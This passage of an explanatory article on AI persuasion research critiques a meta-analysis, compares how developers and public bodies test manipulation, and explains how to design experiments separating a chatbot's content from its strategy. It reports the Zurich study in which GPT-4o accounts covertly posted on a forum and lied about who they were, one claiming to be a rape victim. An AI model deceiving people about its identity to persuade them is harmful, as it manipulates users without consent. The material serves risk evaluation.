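| Claude 3.5 | Conversation | Quiz questions | Compliance | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | Conversation | Politics | Attitude change | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | Attitude change | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Single message | Health | Policy support, intention | 2 |
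| GPT-3 | Single message | Propaganda | Agreement | 1 |
| GPT-3 | Single message | Health | Perceived effectiveness | 2 |
| GPT-3 and 3.5 | Single message | Politics | Policy support | 2 |

No two of the seven studies have the same combination of model, format and topic, even after Hölbling and colleagues grouped the models into three families and the topics into politics, health and "other". The combined analysis describes the studies with six estimated numbers, a baseline and five differences, so it could fit their averages closely whatever the real reasons their results differed. For instance, the GPT-3 study on health measured how effective a message seemed, while the one on politics measured support for a policy. The analysis would count any effect of this difference in measurement as an effect of topic.

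The largest coefficient in the analysis is for format. Single messages did worse than conversations by 0.494, a very large difference by the standards of persuasion research. But GPT-4 was the only model family tested in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health. The analysis can separate format from topic only by assuming that the difference between politics and health in the GPT-3 studies is the same for GPT-4. It also predicts an advantage of 0.442 for GPT-4 in conversations about health, which no study tested.

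This assumption also means the analysis doesn't measure interactions. It adds the separate contributions of model, format and topic, as one would for three message features that don't affect each other. Factors can become significant in a joint analysis because it adjusts for the overlap between them, even if none of them strengthens the others.

With so little data, even small errors matter. The article lists seven results for single messages and five for conversations, but its separate analysis of format gives eight and four. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the combined result may reflect overfitting, where an analysis fits the peculiarities of the studies instead of a general pattern.

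The meta-analysis is also out of date as a comparison with current systems, because its search for studies ended in May 2025. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that differences in model, format and topic explain why newer systems in live conversation now outperform people. This may be true, but the combined analysis is poor evidence for it, because GPT-3 did better than GPT-4, and the Claude models, the newest, did worse.

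### What developers and public bodies test

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe dangers from its models. Cheng and You report that the company rated GPT-4o's persuasive ability a "medium" risk. In one of its tests, which Linch describes, models wrote arguments like those on the Reddit forum Change My View, and contractors rated them. GPT-4o's arguments scored at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. The ratings measured how convincing the arguments looked, not their tactics or outcomes. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and chose to address it through its rules for model behaviour and permitted use.

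Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. The threshold is based on outcomes, namely a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. The company's tests also cover tactics. Akbulut and colleagues describe more fully the methods behind the manipulation results that the company published with Gemini 3 Pro, and add counts of manipulative cues.

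The UK AI Security Institute mainly tests outcomes. Its researchers have measured political attitudes, donations and how long the effects last. They also count claims and ask participants what their partner did, but they use this information to explain the outcomes rather than as a separate measure of danger.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues therefore describe the Act as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They say the same of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and applies to companies that develop large models. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks these companies should assess, but leaves them some choice of method. A company that counted only tactics would have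 little evidence about the harm the code covers.

### Large effects in studies, small effects in the world

None of these tests establishes how much influence an AI system would have outside an experiment. People who expect that influence to be large can cite studies of real elections. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots shifted opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. About one in ten people there and about one in 25 in the US changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

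Researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post replies on Change My View from anonymous accounts without telling the forum's users, which avoided some of the artificiality of paid studies. Linch reports that the accounts' rate of changing people's minds was at the 98th percentile of users, well above GPT-4o's score in OpenAI's ratings. The replies also included lies about who was posting, including one account's claim to be a rape victim. The lies make the experiment hard to defend ethically, but Linch argues that they also make it more realistic, because people who misuse AI persuasion will lie too.

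In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI systems are persuasive but argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. A chatbot can produce a conversation very cheaply, so most of the AI cost is presumably for reaching people.

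Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and found none. One campaign that used chatbots to send text messages got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. The average effect on everyone a campaign targets is

average effect = share who take part × effect on those who do

If the chatbot had been as persuasive as the AI systems in the British experiments, which had an effect of about 13 points, it would have moved the average targeted voter by 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points. If its effect had faded to the 1.9 points found months later in those experiments, the average shift would have been 0.03 points. Persuasive AI can therefore have large effects in studies and barely visible ones in elections.

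Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and then did worse than the polls had predicted. But an AI-generated advertisement differs from a conversation with a chatbot, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. He also mentions OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of the five operations gained much of an audience. That report dates from 2024, and many of the operations simply used ChatGPT to write posts and replies to those posts. His remark that he never sees AI accounts changing anyone's mind online is also weak evidence, because a successful covert account would be hard to recognise.

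The Change My View experiment fits his main argument better than it may seem. People post on that forum because they want others to challenge their opinions, so the AI accounts didn't have to compete very hard for attention. The experiment suggests that AI can persuade people outside paid studies when they are already listening, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could get the attention of someone who isn't interested.

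Competition between messages is another obstacle. In most experiments, people hear from one persuader, while voters hear from both sides, their friends and the news. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* argues that AI-written messages still have to reach people who have little attention to spare and generally distrust political messages. If both sides used equally persuasive systems and reached the same voters, much of the effect would probably cancel out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* gives similar reasons why the worst predictions about AI in recent elections didn't come true.

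Hackenburg and colleagues agree with much of this. They note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, and that it is hard to get unpaid people to have 14-minute conversations. They are less convinced that people will protect themselves by dismissing arguments from AI, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Linch places current AI systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasive ability, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments.

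But even if chatbots were having some influence, the effects would probably not be visible. To measure the effect of text messages from a chatbot, a campaign could randomly choose which voters receive them and later survey everyone, including those who never replied. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment would need about 700,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 points. An election result is far too crude a measure to reveal an effect that small, because it also depends on many other things.

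## How to test content and strategy together in an AI system

Suppose a company wants to know whether political campaigns could misuse its chatbot to change people's views on public policy. It also wants to know whether the danger comes from the facts the chatbot gives, the strategy it follows, or the two together. To answer both questions, an experiment needs five groups of people: one for each combination of two levels of content and two strategies, and a control group. (The company and its results are invented.)

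### The harm, the outcome and the control group

The company should first write down which harm it is worried about, because that determines which outcomes to measure. If campaigns might mislead voters, it should measure opinions and the accuracy of the chatbot's claims. If campaigns might use the chatbot to collect signatures or donations, it has to measure whether people actually sign or donate.

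AI conversations may be an exception to the rule in *Message Generalizations That Support Evidence-Based Persuasive Message Design* that attitudes, intentions and behaviour are interchangeable when comparing messages. In the petition experiment with eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. A company that wanted to limit signing but measured only opinions would have guarded against the wrong strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the strategies' effects on opinions and on signing, but with only eight strategies, the correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8.

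The choice of outcome also affects whom researchers should recruit. The AI systems changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but they increased signing mainly among people who did. An experiment that recruited only opponents could therefore miss most of the effect on behaviour.

The control group should also chat with an AI system, but about a neutral subject. Hackenburg and colleagues used subjects such as recycling and artificial sweeteners. Any effect of chatting for several minutes, or of answering the same question twice, is then the same in every group. Without this group, the company could measure only how the effects in the other groups differ from each other.

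### Crossing claims with strategies

For content, the company compares about five fact-checkable claims per conversation with about twenty. For strategy, it compares telling stories with arguing directly. It randomly assigns each participant to one of the four combinations or to the control group. Suppose it finds these changes in opinion relative to the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | About 5 claims | About 20 claims |
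|---|---|---|
| Stories | 5 points | 7 points |
| Direct argument | 6 points | 10 points |

The extra claims add two points to stories and four to direct argument, so their *main effect* (the average over both strategies) is three points. By the same calculation, direct argument has a main effect of two points. The interaction is 10 − 7 − 6 + 5, or two points.

The company needs all four groups to calculate the interaction, so it can't leave out the stories with twenty claims, even though a story full of facts is awkward.

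Hackenburg and colleagues used a two-by-two experiment to test two methods of training models to persuade, and their results give an idea of the precision that is possible. Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations added 0.26 points (p = 0.230), which implies a standard error of about 0.22 points. The standard error of an interaction is twice as large, so the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 1.2 points. An experiment of similar size could test for an interaction between claims and strategies with similar precision.

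### How many people the experiment needs

Assume that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The total number of people in the comparison is then

N = k × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / (effect in points)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The multiplier k is 4 for a comparison of two equal groups, including a main effect, which compares one half of the participants with the other. For an interaction, k is 16. Each of the four groups has a quarter of the participants, so the variance of its average is 4 × 25² / N, and the variance of the interaction is the sum of all four.

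| Comparison | Effect | People needed | After adjusting for earlier opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version against the control group | 10 points | 98 per group | 35 per group |
| Main effect of claims or strategy | 2 points | 4,900 in total | 1,764 in total |
| Interaction | 2 points | 19,600 in total | 7,056 in total |

The same formula gives O'Keefe and Hoeken's figure of about 780 people for an r of 0.10, which is about five points on this scale.

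For the last column, the company also asks for people's opinions before the conversation. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier ones predict 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the later ones. The company can therefore multiply the number of people by

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

A study should adjust only for things it measured before the conversation. The chatbot's instructions partly determine how many claims it makes and how long the chat lasts, so adjusting for either could hide part of an effect or create a false one.

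A single two-by-two experiment estimates the main effects of both content and strategy, so 4,900 people are enough to answer two questions that would take 9,800 in separate experiments. The interaction is much harder to detect. With 500 people in the four groups, the company would easily see that its chatbot persuades people, but would have only about a 12% chance of detecting a two-point interaction, even after adjusting for earlier opinions. A non-significant interaction would therefore not be evidence that the effects of content and strategy add up.

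The control group should be about twice as large as each of the other four groups, because the company compares all four with it. In their experiment with eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for 2,000 people in the control group and 1,000 in each of the others.

### Many topics and many wordings

If the company tests only one policy, its result may depend on something peculiar to that policy. In their first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had people click a screen repeatedly to raise money for the organisation behind a petition. People who had talked to a persuasive AI system clicked more. Because the experiment included eight petitions, the researchers could discover that this difference was no longer significant without the one on child poverty.

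The number of topics also limits how precisely the company can estimate an average. If it tests all four combinations on every topic, the standard error (SE) of the interaction is given by

SE² = τ² / T + 16 × 25² × 0.36 / N

where T is the number of topics, τ is the standard deviation of the true interaction across topics, and 0.36 is the adjustment for earlier opinions. Suppose that τ is three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average interaction of two points, the company would need roughly the following numbers:

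| Topics | People in the four groups |
|---|---|
| 20 | 60,000 |
| 40 | 12,600 |
| 100 | 8,600 |
| 700 | 7,200 |

With fewer than 18 topics, no number of people would be enough. Adding topics takes little extra work when a language model writes the conversations, so the company should use at least 40.

The topics should also resemble those people would use the chatbot for. Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed between subjects and countries, and they warn that a result from one place may not hold in another. Hackenburg and colleagues drew most of their 707 positions from opinion polls and 15 areas of British policy. They chose the first ten for their moderate support, so that opinions had room to change.

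Writing a new conversation for every participant averages out the quirks of individual texts, but not those of the prompt. If the company writes only one storytelling prompt, and it is clumsy, it will weaken every conversation in that group. The company should therefore write perhaps ten versions of each prompt and assign them at random, as O'Keefe and Hoeken recommend for messages. In one part of the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues drew each prompt at random from a set of 200.

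### Checking what the chatbot did

Vonschallen and colleagues point out that researchers can't directly control what a generative agent says. An instruction to tell a story may therefore also lead a language model to write longer messages, use a warmer tone and make fewer claims.

The company therefore needs a *manipulation check*, a test of whether the instructions changed what they were meant to change and nothing else. For each group, coders who don't know the chatbot's instructions should record the number of claims and words, the tone, and whether the chatbot told a story.

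Suppose the transcripts show that the storytelling chatbot made only 12 claims when it was supposed to make 20. At the rate of 0.30 points per claim from the 2025 experiments, the eight missing claims would reduce its effect by 2.4 points. That shortfall alone could explain why stories did worse than direct argument, but a company that hadn't read the transcripts would attribute the difference to the storytelling.

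Asking participants about their reactions, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the petition experiment, can help explain why a strategy worked. But their answers are a poor substitute for transcripts, because people who were persuaded for some other reason may rate everything highly.

If some conversations fail the check, the company should still include them in its main analysis. A chatbot might stop telling its story when a participant is hostile. If the company dropped those conversations, the storytelling group would contain fewer hostile people than the other groups, and stories would look more persuasive than they are.

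### Ways to isolate a strategy

A failed check means that the company has to control the chatbot's behaviour more tightly. It has three main options, each with a cost:

| Remedy | What stays the same | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the length | The amount of text | A story takes up room that direct argument can use for claims |
| Match the claims | The facts | Stories become crowded, and the chatbot can't choose facts to suit the person |
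| Remove one component | The rest of the instructions | The result depends on which other components remain |

Fixing the length is harder than it sounds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI systems to messages as short as those of human debaters, some models regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore calculated a new target for each model every day:

next target = (desired average − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

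Here p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If a model should average 54 words and has averaged 64 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (54 − 0.4 × 64) / 0.6, or about 47 words. The method worked, but it matches only average message length. A model that starts out too wordy will write shorter messages later in the study, so researchers who use the method should run all their groups on the same days.

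To match the claims, the company could prepare twenty accurate claims on each topic and tell the chatbot to use either all twenty or the same five under both strategies. This is the best option for finding out whether a strategy works better with more facts, because the facts are identical under both strategies. But a chatbot may persuade people partly by finding a fact that answers their particular objection, and a fixed list makes that harder.

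The company should not match the number of claims afterwards by comparing only transcripts that contain the same number. Participants who ask many questions get more claims from a chatbot, so the storytelling conversations with twenty claims would come disproportionately from inquisitive people, while a chatbot that argues directly might make twenty claims to anyone.

Removing one component suits a company that already has a working system. *Just the Facts* (2026) used this approach to find out why talking to a chatbot weakens belief in conspiracy theories. One version of the chatbot had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, and it did much worse than the others. Another could give facts but wasn't told to persuade, and it still reduced belief by 11.6 points on average, about as much as the full system. A version told to be brief wrote about half as much. Every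 version except the one without facts had at least a 97% probability of keeping at least half of the full effect.

These results are good evidence that the chatbot needs facts or reasoned counterarguments, but they can't separate the effects of the two because the researchers removed both at once. The estimate for removing the instruction to persuade is also imprecise. The interval for the difference between the version without it and the full system runs from −3.7 to 4.9 points, so removing the instruction could have changed the chatbot's effect by about two-fifths.

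Removing components one at a time can also give a false impression of how they work together. Take the story and the reminder of freedom from the blood donation letters, which add three and four points when used alone:

| | Effects overlap | Effects add up | Effects strengthen each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 4 points | 7 points | 10 points |
| Loss from removing the story | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points |
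| Loss from removing the reminder | 1 point | 4 points | 7 points |

If the effects of content and strategy overlap, each component looks nearly useless because the other makes up for its absence. If they strengthen each other, the losses from removing each component separately add up to 13 points, which is more than the whole effect.

*DiPS* (2026) describes an AI operator that tries to persuade residents in a disaster simulation. Its success rate fell to 80% when the researchers removed its ability to look up stored material, and fell by a similar amount when they removed its explicit strategy instructions. They conclude that the system relies on the combination of its components, but both losses would also occur if the components' effects just added up. The researchers would need to test a version that lacks both components to tell the difference.

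### Accuracy and lasting effects

A chatbot that makes more claims may also make more false ones, so the company should check the claims in every group. It should report the number of false claims per conversation as well as the percentage, because people hear more false claims when three out of thirty are false (10%) than when one out of five is (20%).

Measuring accuracy can also reveal a better option that measuring persuasion alone would miss. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models to imitate persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, although it had no detectable effect on persuasion.

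The company should ask for people's opinions again several months later, because a change that disappears within a week is less worrying than one that lasts until an election. The later survey needs many more participants because the remaining effect is likely to be smaller. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI systems' initial effect was 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained months later. By the formula above, detecting the initial effect takes about 60 people per group, while detecting the remaining effect takes about 2,700. Adjusting for earlier opinions will help less in the later survey, since answers many months apart are less closely correlated.

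Some people also won't answer the later survey. About 69% of the participants in those experiments did. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the immediate and later effects from the same conversations, so the decline wasn't simply due to different people answering.

Tests also need to account for people who drop out during the experiment. In two of the experiments, people who talked to human persuaders were slightly more likely to leave before giving their final opinion. The researchers used *Lee bounds*, which removes people from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have the same share remaining. This is done in two separate calculations, one removing the people with the highest results and the other removing those with the lowest. The AI systems kept their advantage in both.

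Measuring lasting harm also conflicts with preventing it. Participants should learn at the end of a study which claims were false. Akbulut and colleagues required theirs to watch a video and pass a quiz about the study. But correcting false claims probably shortens their effect, so a later follow-up can't show how long the effect would last in people who never receive a correction.

### Reporting the results

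The company should report the absolute effects first, so that readers don't mistake the two-point advantage of direct argument for the chatbot's whole effect. The main effects and the interaction should come next, each with a confidence interval for the average and a prediction interval for a new topic. With 40 topics and 12,600 people in the four groups, its report might look like this:

| Result | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval for a new topic |
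|---|---|---|---|
| Direct argument with 20 claims, against control | 10 points | 8.6 to 11.4 | 1.8 to 18.2 |
| Main effect of more claims | 3 points | 2.2 to 3.8 | −1.1 to 7.1 |
| Main effect of direct argument | 2 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | −2.1 to 6.1 |
| Interaction | 2 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | −4.2 to 8.2 |

The chatbot would very likely persuade people on a new topic, but we would be much less sure which version would do best. On average, the extra claims clearly help direct argument more than stories (a positive interaction), but on about a quarter of topics they would help stories more.

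A report should also avoid inferring an interaction from two separate tests. If adding claims has a significant effect with direct argument (p = 0.03) but not with stories (p = 0.10), the two effects may still be almost the same size. Only the confidence interval for the interaction shows how much they differ.

Publishing the transcripts would let others check the coding, but transcripts labeled with their results could also help someone train a more persuasive model. Partly for this reason, the UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow its researchers to share most of their transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues instead published their measurements and 24 example conversations.

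### When to test one feature

A company doesn't need a two-by-two design for every decision. If its chatbot is already too persuasive, it may only want to know whether a particular safeguard, such as a length limit or a warning to users, helps. It can randomly assign people to the full system with or without the safeguard. If the safeguard reduces the effect from ten points to six, an experiment that adjusts for people's earlier opinions needs only about 440 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company doesn't have to know whether a length limit works by removing claims or by giving people time to think, as long as it works on the system people will use.

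Testing one feature alone is also sensible when the rest of a message is fixed, or when a company has twenty strategies and wants to find the two most promising before testing them in combination with different content. But a company that plans to use two safeguards together should test them together. If each one lowers the effect by four points mainly by reducing the number of claims, using both may lower it by little more than four.
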